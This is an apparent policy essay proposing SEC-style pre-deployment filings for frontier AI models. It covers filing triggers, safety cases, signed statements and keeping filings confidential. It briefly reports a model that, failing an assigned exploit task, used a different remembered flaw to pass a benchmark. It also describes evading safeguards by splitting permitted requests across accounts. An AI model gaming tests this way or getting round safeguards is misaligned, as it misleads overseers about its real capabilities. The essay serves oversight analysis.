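Companies are usually in a hurry to launch. If they must file a document first, they will press their safety researchers to finish it, and the researchers may do it badly and have less time for more useful work. Tying the filing requirement to release also suggests that a model is harmless until then. A slow review could even encourage a company to keep its best model in-house for longer, where outsiders know less about it and the public can't use it. These are good reasons to prefer quarterly reports, or a report due within a month of release.

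Quarterly reports rely on results from earlier models as evidence about later ones. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and the safeguards have some margin. If progress speeds up, three-month-old results may describe a much weaker model. A quarterly report may also arrive after a model has launched, too late for the staff's comments to affect the launch.

Requiring developers to file a draft when they first use a model internally would prevent much of the rush before release. They would write most of the safety case while their staff were getting to know the model, and would only have to amend it before release. They also could no longer avoid review by keeping the model in-house. A serious gap that reviewers found late would still cause some delay, but that delay might be justified.

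### Updates and substantial modifications

The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any model that is new or has a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it significantly changes how the developer deploys the model, such as by adding a feature or releasing the weights, and makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. An official would have 180 days to write more detailed criteria. The bill doesn't define "new", so a developer could retrain a model, improve it a great deal, and call the result an update if the product and its features stayed the same. The criteria would therefore need to cover retraining.

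Renaming a model achieves less in the EU, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything its developer does after the main training run as work on the same model. The guidelines count a modified model as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that this test applies only to other companies that modify the model. The original developer must instead update its Model Report when the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it has new tools or more inference compute. Kwon and Casper observe that the developer judges what is material. They describe a model that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, though the company considered each change too small to report.

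Each version should be compared with the last one the regulator reviewed. Suppose a developer must report a rise of five points on a hacking test, and each monthly update adds two. The third update would have to be reported, because it scores six points above the last reviewed version. If the developer compared each update only with the month before, none would ever count. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing models' abilities or their answers to individual questions. Where this is impractical, it suggests using the amount of fine-tuning compute and data as a proxy.

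A change that counts need not require a whole new filing. A company that already reports to the SEC can often register more shares on Form S-3, which is shorter because it refers to the company's existing reports instead of repeating them. A supplement for a model could do the same and add only:

- what the developer changed since the last reviewed version
- which tests it repeated, and the results
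- which parts of the safety case depend on the change, and why they still hold.

If the developer couldn't fill in the last item, it would have to submit a full filing. It should release urgent fixes to safeguards immediately and file the supplement afterward.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that specific rules are easier to enforce but become outdated, while broad principles adapt better but leave companies less certain of their duties. A regulator could combine the two by listing changes that always require a supplement, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, and adding a general duty to report anything that undermines the safety case.

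*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the possibility of models that learn continuously, which would leave no separate updates to report. The regulator would then need fixed filing dates as well. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting internal models' test scores at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, and supplements could follow the same schedule.

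### One model from January to August

A hypothetical developer spends $3 billion a year on AI research. In January it trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. In March its staff start using the model to write training code, and in May several partners start using it in their businesses. The developer releases it to everyone in June. In August it trains the model further and lets it run programs on users' computers.

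| Rule | January: training | March: internal use | May: partners | June: release | August: update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute above 10^26 | Caught | No new event | No new event | No new event | No new event |
| Spending above $1 billion, with quarterly reports | Reported in April | Reported in April | Reported in July | Reported in July | Reported in October |
| Measured capability | No results yet | Caught if the developer tests it | No new event | No new event | Caught if scores rise |
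| First internal use | Missed | Caught | No new event | No new event | No new event |
| First outside access | Missed | Missed | Caught | No new event | No new event |
| General release | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught only if the model counts as new |
| Suggested combination | Short notice | Draft filing | Amended filing | Final filing | Supplement |

If the regulator's staff took four weeks to review the draft, as SEC staff usually do, their first letter would arrive in April, before any partner had the model. If the developer filed only at release, the letter would come in July. Under the quarterly rule, the regulator would read about the launch after it had happened.

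Now suppose the developer keeps the large model for its own staff and gives partners and the public a distilled version that took 3 × 10^25 operations. A rule based only on the compute behind each released model would not apply in May, June or August. Under the combined rule, the developer would still have filed a draft on the large model in March. It would also have to file the distilled version if that version was no more than a year behind the best models on the regulator's tests.

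## Writing the filing: test results, safety case and signed statements

The filing has to give the regulator's staff the facts about a new model and the developer's reasons for thinking it safe enough to release. The EU's Model Report covers much of the same ground. A complete filing would contain:

- a description of the model and of the tools, memory and safeguards that come with it
- the results of all evaluations relevant to severe risks, with the methods and test conditions
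- the safeguards, and what happened when testers tried to get past them
- the measures that protect the model's weights from theft
- incidents so far, including any during training and testing
- known gaps in the tests and safeguards
- the release plan, including what would make the developer pause or withdraw the model
- the safety case, which connects all this to the conclusion.

### The facts

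Even the description of the model can leave out essential details. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. These details affect the risk, because a model that edits the code behind Gmail can do much more damage than one that only answers researchers' questions.

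Test scores need the same care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a 60-question test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra answered 63% correctly, well below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. But it had refused to answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. Staff who saw only one of these scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

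Memory can inflate a score. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different one from its training and used that to break in. For each test, the developer should therefore report which version of the model it used, whether the safeguards were on, how it counted refusals, how many attempts and how much time the model had, and whether the model might have already seen the answers.

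Known gaps need their own part of the filing because good test results can hide them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one such gap. A filter that performs well in tests still does nothing for conversations that never pass through it.

### How a safety case is built

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

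A developer can support a claim in a safety case in two main ways. It can divide the claim into parts, for example by listing the kinds of attack a model might assist, which works only if the list is complete. It can also replace a claim that is hard to test with an easier one. For example, it can show that the model fails a set of practice tasks, instead of showing directly that the model can't find flaws in real software. The practice tasks must then be realistic. The safety case should state these assumptions, along with the best objections to each step, which specialists call "defeaters".

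In the template, the developer describes an attacker, a method and a target, such as an amateur looking for flaws in a power grid's software. The developer then picks practice tasks that require the same skills and tests whether the model lets the amateur perform like a more skilled attacker. If the model doesn't, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous.

This was the simplest argument available in 2024, but it no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser with almost no human help. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. The safety case for such a model has to rely on the safeguards.

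### A worked example for cyber risk

OpenAI's system card is not laid out as a safety case, but one could arrange its evidence into a short one. The main claim would be that releasing Astra won't give attackers an unacceptable amount of help in breaking into well-protected critical systems. The argument divides attackers by how they get access to the model:

1. Ordinary users can't get this help. With its outer safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber prompts designed to trick earlier models. Four private organizations then tried to get past the full set of safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. **(Weakest step)**
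2. Users with wider access are defenders who won't misuse it. OpenAI verifies them and requires individuals to use extra account security. A mistake here would be costly, since wider access raises the share of exploit-writing tasks that Astra completes from 2.4% to 92%.
3. Nobody steals the weights. OpenAI encrypts them and restricts who can reach them.

This case assumes that attackers have no other way in. It also covers only human misuse, so OpenAI would need a separate case for harm Astra might cause on its own initiative.

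The first step is the weakest because it treats "testers found no serious jailbreak" as if it meant "attackers can't get help". OpenAI itself warns that someone could combine individually permitted requests, spread over several sessions and accounts, into an attack. That person might never make a forbidden request and so wouldn't need a jailbreak. The card's account of jailbreak testing doesn't describe anyone trying this. A reviewer should send a comment like the following:

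> You write that a user could combine permitted requests across several accounts into an attack. Please tell us whether any tester tried to develop a working exploit this way, how many accounts and hours they used, and how far they got. If nobody tried, please run this test or explain which safeguard would stop the attack and how you know.

If OpenAI ran this test but left it out of the public card, it could answer in a paragraph. Otherwise, it would have to run the test, strengthen a safeguard or narrow its claim.

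Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the 2024 template lacks an argument connecting its claim about new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence for it. Part of that evidence is that the developer monitors for such attacks. But monitoring can only reveal an attack once somebody has started it, so the developer still has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

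### What reviewers have found

Google DeepMind's safety case was meant to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. It depended on the assumption that a model would need to be as stealthy as a top human saboteur to cause such harm. The reviewers found little support for this assumption beyond an analogy with human employees, since ordinary oversight has usually stopped them from sabotaging their companies.

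They also found counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. These incidents show that one bad change can get through ordinary controls and cause enormous damage even when nobody is trying to hide it. Because both were accidents, they aren't evidence of how easily a model could hide its intentions.

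The reviewers nevertheless praised the case for setting out its argument unusually clearly. That clarity made the weak premise much easier to find, and a regulator should take care not to penalize developers for being clear.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found a weakness in the survey's key question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability available was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

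METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Staff reviewing an unreleased model wouldn't have months of public use to consider, so they would need better evidence in the filing.

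Feakins and colleagues argue more broadly that AI developers usually write safety cases after building a model, whereas engineers in other industries begin at the design stage. We consider aircraft safe because of many engineering decisions made during development, as well as successful test flights. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made. This is another reason to require a draft when staff first use a model internally, though even that draft would come after most of the training.

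### What a 2026 system card leaves out

The Astra card is long and often frank, but it covers some parts of the proposed filing only briefly:

| Part of the filing | In the card | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Summarized | A few general paragraphs on data and training; no model size or training compute |
| Test results and conditions | Present | Scores, treatment of refusals, tools and possible contamination for many tests |
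| Safeguards and their tests | Summarized | Public summary of a longer internal report |
| Security of weights | Summarized | Types of protection, but no results of attempts to steal the weights |
| Incidents | Summarized | Controls adopted after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Known gaps | Present | For example, one way of accessing Astra lacks monitoring for misaligned behavior |
| Release plan | Summarized | Access in phases, without dates or conditions for each phase |
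| Safety case | Absent | Threats, evidence and a conclusion, without a structured argument connecting them |
| Signed statements | Absent | Attributes the decision to "OpenAI leadership" |

OpenAI's leaders used an internal Safeguards Report to decide whether to launch, and that report contains details that could help attackers. Anthropic gave some outside reviewers text cut from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Developers therefore already write much of what a regulator would want to read, and the filing might take less extra work than its length suggests.

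Some of this material should go only to the government. Kolt and colleagues' 2024 scheme divides a cybersecurity report by audience. Only the government would learn which software components a developer used in training, what vulnerabilities those components had, and whether the developer intended the model for offensive or defensive work. Other participating developers and selected experts, along with the government, would receive the results of capability tests, full reports of break-ins and leaked weights, and a description of the company's security standards.

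Under that division, too many test results would now be shared. Astra found previously unknown flaws in real products during its evaluations, and OpenAI withheld the products' names because the flaws might not have been fixed yet. Nobody should send that information to a group of competing companies. If developers put such results in a separate annex, the regulator could share the rest without editing it first.

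### Standard forms or free argument

Standard forms make it easier to compare developers. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows how much they differed. Meta's policy covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's also covered manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. A form with a line for each risk would at least show which ones a developer hadn't assessed.

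A form could also make it harder to change a standard unnoticed. Anthropic used to apply its threshold for novel weapons to AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. The Next Web writes that by Anthropic's latest risk report, the threshold applied only to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but the regulator should require the developer to also report results against the old wording for at least one more filing.

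But forms go out of date. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests before Astra because its models had become too good at them, and Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that this test will soon stop being useful too. A form written in 2025 might still require those scores. Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules can also encourage box-ticking, and developers would soon learn which stock phrases drew no comment.

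A free-form argument lets a developer explain a risk that nobody thought of when writing the form, but it is slow to check. The six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person.

The best solution is probably to use forms for the facts and free argument for the safety case, with a few questions that every case must answer:

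- What decision does the case support?
- Which system and which users does it cover?
- What counts as severe harm?
- How long does the case remain valid, and what result would invalidate it?

Google DeepMind's case left all of these at least partly unclear. The last one matters particularly when a case depends on a model's weakness, because the developer is usually trying to make its models stronger.

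*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, supports somewhat more standardization. It found that many safety cases don't specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is, and it proposes templates that would require these details. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because a case should fit a particular system and change with it. These positions are compatible if the template prescribes what a developer must disclose about its evidence and leaves the argument to the developer. Schuett and colleagues would start with broad principles under close supervision and add specific rules as regulators learn more. That approach seems right for the questions above too.

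### Who should sign

In a fictional scenario about a company called Unicorn AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation has the developer name a chief safety officer in its safety framework. That person is accountable for carrying it out and receives the government's letters. One contact is convenient, but one person can't vouch for everything in a filing. It would be better to divide the statements among the people who know whether they are true:

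| Statement | Signer | Grounds for a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| We ran these tests as described and left out no relevant result | Head of evaluations | Knowingly false, or careless about something easy to check |
| This is how we protect the weights, and these are the incidents we know of | Head of security | Same |
| I believe this safety case, and it includes the strongest objections I know of | Chief safety officer | Signer didn't believe it or hid an objection |
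| We will follow this release plan or tell you before we change it | Chief executive | Company departs from the plan without notice |

Outside testers would sign only their own reports, much as an auditor is responsible only for the accounts it certified in a prospectus. The chief safety officer's statement is an opinion, so it shouldn't be an offense just because its argument turns out to be wrong. Otherwise nobody sensible would sign a safety case for a new kind of model.

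Factual statements need some protection too, because careful people make mistakes. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests 19 days after launch because it had set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic wrote that none of the employees in its survey believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. If every such error led to a fine, lawyers would make the statements vaguer, and employees would hesitate to report problems in their own work.

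Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers with safe harbors like those in environmental and financial regulation. A simple version would excuse an honest error if the developer corrected it within, say, ten business days of discovering it. A signer who lied, ignored a colleague's warning or concealed a known mistake would get no protection. The rule should cover only liability for errors in the filing, so people harmed by the model could still sue the developer for that harm.

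## Keeping the filing secret

Journalists, foreign spies and a developer's rivals would have reasons to read a pre-deployment filing. Some could request it under public records law, while others might get it through a leak or theft. No statute can prevent theft. A well-written one can block most records requests, but the leading American bill doesn't protect the model report itself.

### What FOIA protects

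Under FOIA, a federal agency must hand over a record to anyone who asks unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government got from someone else. For decades, courts usually treated commercial or financial information as confidential only if its release would cause the company substantial competitive harm.

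The Supreme Court dropped that test in 2019. The Argus Leader, a newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. According to the Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. Justice Breyer and two colleagues wanted a third condition, that release would genuinely harm the owner's business. They objected that without it, a company and an agency could keep a record from the public whenever both wished.

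The court didn't decide whether the government's promise is necessary. The Justice Department's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* advises agencies that if the government said nothing about confidentiality, it is enough that the company kept the information secret. If the government indicated that it would publish the information, the company usually can't claim it expected confidentiality. An AI regulator that plans to publish part of the record after launch should therefore specify, before anyone files, which parts it promises to keep secret and for how long.

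*Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (Varadarajan, 2024) describes two appeals court decisions that have since limited the exemption. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that information must be commercial in itself, so the government couldn't withhold the names of companies that supplied it with a drug for executions just because publicity might cost them business. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled on a science writer's request for a drugmaker's clinical study reports. It held that an agency must also show that release would foreseeably harm the company's commercial or financial interests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) showed this and kept its redactions. As of early 2024, no other appeals court had ruled on whether agencies must show such harm.

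These limits create a problem for AI filings. Suppose a filing contains the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to obtain a dangerous pathogen. Publishing them could endanger many people, but Exemption 4 protects only the developer's business. The agency would have to argue that the prompts are commercial information and that releasing them would cost the developer money. It probably could, because the prompts reveal a flaw in a product, but public safety shouldn't depend on that argument. The government could also classify the passage, which would bring it under a different exemption but limit who could work on it.

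Incident reports might have even less protection. A district court held that consumer complaints about Juul e-cigarettes, which the FDA had on file, weren't commercial information. A requester could make the same argument about a report that a model had deceived its developer.

### How a company asks the SEC for secrecy

Emerging growth companies don't need Exemption 4, because under section 6(e) of the Securities Act, in the U.S. Code, nobody can compel the SEC to disclose their drafts. The SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024) advises other companies to consider a request under Rule 83 for both the draft and their letters to the staff. The eCFR's *Confidential treatment procedures under the Freedom of Information Act* sets out how that works:

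1. The company marks every page as confidential and sends a written request along with the document.
2. The SEC doesn't rule on the request until somebody asks for the document under FOIA.
3. The company then has ten days to justify the secrecy. It may have to explain what harm disclosure would do, how it has guarded the information and how easily a competitor could find it elsewhere.
4. The SEC sends a preliminary decision, and the company has ten days to respond. If the final decision goes against the company, it has another ten days to appeal to the SEC's general counsel.
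5. If the appeal fails, the SEC releases the document ten days later unless the company has gone to federal court.

If a company doesn't request confidentiality, the SEC presumes it has given up its claim to secrecy. A request expires after ten years unless the company renews it. Ten years is much longer than necessary for a model's coding scores, because competitors will soon overtake them. It may be too short for instructions that help someone make a weapon, and the public would depend on the developer to remember the renewal. An AI statute should set different periods for different kinds of information and make the regulator responsible for protecting the dangerous parts.

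Rule 83 is only a procedure, so it can't protect anything FOIA doesn't already exempt. A company can also weaken its protection by speaking publicly about an offering, which the SEC warns may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft. Anthropic took that risk when it announced its draft in June 2026. AI developers like to promote models before release, so a statute should make clear that announcing a filing doesn't end the confidentiality of its contents.

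### The gap in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would create an under secretary for AI security, exempts some documents from FOIA, but not the ones most like a pre-deployment filing. Section 5 exempts verifiers' assessments and the summaries and supporting materials that the under secretary receives under that section. Section 4, which requires a report on each new model and an unredacted copy for the under secretary, has no FOIA exemption.

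Section 4 requires the under secretary to limit access to incident reports and internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. That rule only restricts access within the government and wouldn't block a FOIA request. It also doesn't cover the uncut model reports. If a developer cut a paragraph from its public report because the paragraph would help attackers, the under secretary would have to justify withholding it under Exemption 4.

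Even the exemption in section 5 could be clearer. A secrecy statute enacted since 2009 can exempt records from FOIA only if it cites the paragraph of FOIA that allows for such statutes. Section 6(e) of the Securities Act does this, while the bill cites FOIA only as a whole. A court might honor the exemption anyway, but Congress could avoid the dispute by copying the wording of section 6(e) and applying it to everything developers send under either section. That wording would also help against demands outside FOIA, such as a subpoena in a private lawsuit.

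The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential information without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. This may deter an official from passing a filing to a friend at a rival company, but it won't deter a foreign intelligence service.

### Sharing with states and allies

Each additional recipient of a filing is another possible source of a leak. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and, apparently, verifiers' full assessments. Federal FOIA doesn't apply to state offices, and the bill doesn't exempt their copies from state records laws. California exempts the incident reports and internal-risk summaries it receives under SB 53, but another state might not. A journalist could ask the least protective state for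 a document the Commerce Department had refused to release. Congress could prevent this by overriding state records laws for these documents, or by letting state officials read them on a federal system without keeping copies.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only the information they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it once it has served its purpose. They may share it with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. However, the EU's general law on access to documents allows disclosure when the public interest overrides a company's commercial interests. Exemption 4 has no such balancing test, as the Second Circuit pointed out in the clinical study case. In principle, the EU could therefore disclose a safety result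 that was kept secret in the US.

Allied testers such as the UK AI Security Institute could review a filing without holding a full copy of it. An ally could send two specialists to read the sensitive parts in the United States and receive the rest electronically.

### Thefts from regulators

In 2016, hackers stole confidential filings from EDGAR. According to the SEC's complaint of January 2019, a Ukrainian hacker got around the system's login controls and copied test filings, which companies upload to check that a document will go through. Some contained real earnings results the companies hadn't announced yet. Traders used the stolen files to trade before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. In one case prosecutors described, a company uploaded a test filing at 3:32 p.m. and the hackers had it six minutes later. By 3:59 a trader had bought about $2.4 million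 of the company's shares, and the results came out at 4:02.

The SEC patched the flaw in 2016 but didn't learn until August 2017 that the thieves might have traded on what they took. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, announced the breach the following month.

Two other thefts are closer to what might happen to an AI filing. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, which it was reviewing. Some appeared online in January, and the agency said somebody had altered them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. A thief could do the same to a safety case by deleting a caveat or inventing a failed test, so the regulator should be ready to publish the genuine passage quickly.

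In January 2024, hackers broke into an online system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency kept chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no evidence that the hackers had taken any files, but warned the companies that the hackers might have done so. A collection of AI safety filings would be a similar target, because each filing would list the weakest parts of a developer's safeguards.

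### Trading on early access

People can also profit from a filing without stealing it. *Run EDGAR Run* (Rogers, Skinner and Zechman, 2017) studied reports of share purchases and sales by company insiders, which the SEC sent to paying subscribers and also posted on its website. In more than half of cases the subscribers got them first, by roughly ten seconds on average, and share prices started moving before the public could read the reports. This advantage came from the way the SEC distributed the documents, and nobody had to break a rule to get it.

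In *Stock Picking Skills of SEC Employees* (2014), Rajgopal and White studied SEC employees' trades, using records they obtained through FOIA. They calculated that an investor who bought the American shares the employees bought, and bet against those they sold, would have beaten the market by about 8.5% a year. The gains came from well-timed sales, some shortly before the SEC took action against the company. The SEC replied that its rules had required employees to sell shares before working on certain cases. That could explain the timing without any intent to profit, but the employees would still have avoided losses that other shareholders suffered.

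Company insiders have the same opportunity while comment letters are private. *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales* (Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans, 2016) found that insiders sold more than usual before letters about revenue recognition became public. Share prices fell slightly on release and kept drifting down afterwards, particularly where insiders had sold more. This doesn't prove that the letters caused the sales, since an executive who knows the accounts are weak has reason to sell anyway.

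Publicly traded companies now own several leading AI laboratories. Someone who knew that reviewers had found a serious flaw in a model might expect a delayed launch and bet against its developer. A ban on such trading would have to cover the staff of the developer and the regulator, outside verifiers, and testers from other agencies. It should also cover trades in the shares of competitors and chip suppliers, and bets on launch dates in prediction markets.

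### Leaks to the press

Journalists often learn that a company has confidentially filed for an IPO. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Bullish had done so, about five weeks before the company filed publicly. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported the same about the chat service Discord. Neither outlet published the draft filing. These examples don't show how often such filings leak, because nobody outside the SEC can count the companies that filed, decided against an IPO and never appeared in the news.

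News that a company has filed leaks more easily than the contents of the filing, probably because bankers, lawyers, auditors and employees all know about a planned IPO, and any of them can confirm it in one sentence without handing over a document. Many people would also know about a model under review.

Government plans on AI have leaked too. Politico published a draft executive order in May 2026, and Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the EU might investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither leak revealed a developer's test results. It is harder to know whether CAISI or another tester has ever lost confidential results, since neither the tester nor the developer has much reason to announce it. CAISI has been testing models under these agreements only since 2024, so even a clean record wouldn't be strong evidence that its security is good.

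### Three kinds of leak

A leak could reveal that a filing exists, what it says, or details that would help an attacker. The damage and the best safeguard differ in each case:

| What leaks | Who could use it | How long it matters | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a filing exists | Rivals planning a launch; traders | Until the developer announces the model | Let the developer announce it; trading bans |
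| What it says | Rivals; traders; critics of the developer | Months, or longer for trade secrets | FOIA exemption; few readers; access logs |
| Details that help an attacker | Criminals; hostile governments | Until someone fixes the flaw, or indefinitely | Separate annex in a reading room |

The first kind of leak, that a developer has filed a model, does the least harm, and trying to prevent it would probably be a waste of effort. A rival that learns of the filing may rush its own launch, which is a real harm, but it would often find out from employees or customers anyway. The regulator could refuse to confirm or deny any filing until the developer announces it.

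A leak of a filing's contents is more damaging because it could make developers less candid. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's email. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly sent it less information electronically. An AI developer that doubted the regulator could keep filings secret might likewise leave out its most worrying results, or describe them too vaguely for the staff to ask useful questions.

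With the third kind, an apology or a fine afterwards does little good, because nobody can make an attacker forget a working jailbreak. The model's weights, the most valuable secret, needn't be in the filing, because reviewers can read the evidence and test the model through a connection to the developer's computers. If the government needs its own copy for classified tests, as under Senator Mark Warner's July bill, it should keep that copy on a separate system that the filing staff can't access.

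### Choosing safeguards

A reading room is a place on the developer's premises where reviewers can see a document without taking it away. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their annual auditors to use one, and restrict note-taking and copying. Reading rooms also have a legal advantage, because FOIA generally covers only documents that an agency created or obtained. It therefore wouldn't cover a file that stays with the developer, although it might cover the reviewers' own notes.

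Using reading rooms for the whole filing would make the review much worse. Staff couldn't put two developers' safety cases side by side, and they would have trouble writing precise comments from memory. The developer could also watch which pages they read and guess what worried them. If a model later caused harm, the company under investigation would hold the only copy of the evidence. The regulator could reduce that last problem by keeping a digital fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word.

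Documents aren't necessarily safe with developers either. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and taken details about the design of its technology. A reading room protects a file from weaknesses in the regulator's security, so it is worth the inconvenience only if the developer's security is better than the regulator's.

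Access logs are cheap and help trace leaks. If a passage appears in a newspaper, the regulator can check who opened the filing, and small differences between readers' copies can identify the source. But a log won't show that a reviewer described a result over dinner, and a hacker who bypasses the login, as in the EDGAR case, may never appear in it. Logs are most useful for deterring staff who know they are among the few people recorded as having opened the filing.

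*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, including ones for nuclear and chemical facilities, to design options for AI developers. The strictest option includes inspections and independent government attempts to break into a developer's systems. A regulator that keeps information about every developer's weaknesses in one place should meet at least the same standard. An outside team should try to break into the regulator's systems before the first filing arrives, and regularly afterwards.

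The annex is probably the most useful safeguard because it lets the regulator apply strict protection to a few pages and handle the rest normally. The FRONTIER Act already allows verifiers to put sensitive material in a confidential annex to their assessments. In a model filing, the developer might report in the main text that testers got past a biological safeguard in 3 of 200 attempts and that it has since blocked two of the three methods they used. The annex would contain the prompts and the method that still works. Only a few cleared reviewers would read it, in the reading room, and they would tell their colleagues whether it supports the main text.

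A developer might use the annex to hide embarrassing results from most of the staff. Scores, conclusions and known gaps should therefore always stay in the main text, and only instructions an attacker could follow should go in the annex. Reviewers should be able to move any other passage back to the main text. In a related SEC practice, companies identify sensitive passages in their replies so that SEC staff don't repeat them in comment letters. An AI regulator's staff could similarly refer to "the second method in the annex" instead of describing it, so their letters would need few cuts before publication.

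## Commenting on the filing: what SEC comment letters change

Researchers have studied the SEC's comment letters since the agency began publishing them in 2005, mostly by tracking what happened afterwards to companies' documents, share prices and accounts. They have good evidence that the documents change, but showing that investors benefit is much harder, because the companies that receive the most comments often had the most problems to begin with.

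### Changes to the prospectus

Some changes are easy to trace to a letter. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, had a graphic in its IPO filing that readers could have taken to show its own revenue. According to Fortune (2015), it eventually revised the graphic to make clear that it showed sales for the whole industry. After the SEC asked questions before Twitter's 2013 IPO, the company changed and expanded its description of how it counted some of its sales. These changes improved the filings but didn't make either company a better investment. By June 2015 Etsy's shares had fallen almost 50% from their first day's closing price.

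Many comments are about narrower accounting points. Audit Analytics found that 66% of the companies it evaluated in 2016 got at least one question about shares they had granted before the IPO, and 45% did in early 2018. If a company undervalues those shares, it understates its expenses and overstates its profit.

Comparing a first draft with the final version doesn't show whether SEC staff caused a change, because the company might have made it anyway. McKenna and Usvyatsky faced this problem with SpaceX, whose filing gained material about an agreement with Anthropic. They had to ask how much of it SpaceX had added voluntarily.

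Lowry, Michaely and Volkova (2020), in *Information Revealed through the Regulatory Process*, avoided this problem by looking at which subjects grew. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a text belongs to each group. They then compared texts using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over all topics, where *p* is a topic's share of one text and *q* is its share of the other. The sum is zero when the two mixes are identical. In an earlier version of the study, *Information Revelation Through Regulatory Process* (2016), they counted an average of 3.8 letters per company.

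They found that companies added disclosure on the topics the SEC had raised. This is the best evidence that IPO letters change documents, since a company redrafting for its own reasons would be unlikely to pick the same topics as the staff. But a topic model measures only how much a company writes about something, so three new paragraphs on revenue would count as fuller disclosure even if investors learned nothing from them.

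SEC staff also seem to adapt their letters to what companies leave out. The JOBS Act of 2012 let smaller companies provide two years of audited accounts instead of three, and report the pay of three executives instead of five. Agarwal, Gupta and Israelsen (2017), in *Hard and Soft Information*, studied how companies and SEC staff responded. In part of the analysis, they matched companies on factors such as size, industry, underwriter and research spending. They found that forceful words in the letters, such as "must" and "clearly", and requests for numbers, such as "how much" and "quantify", became more common under the act.

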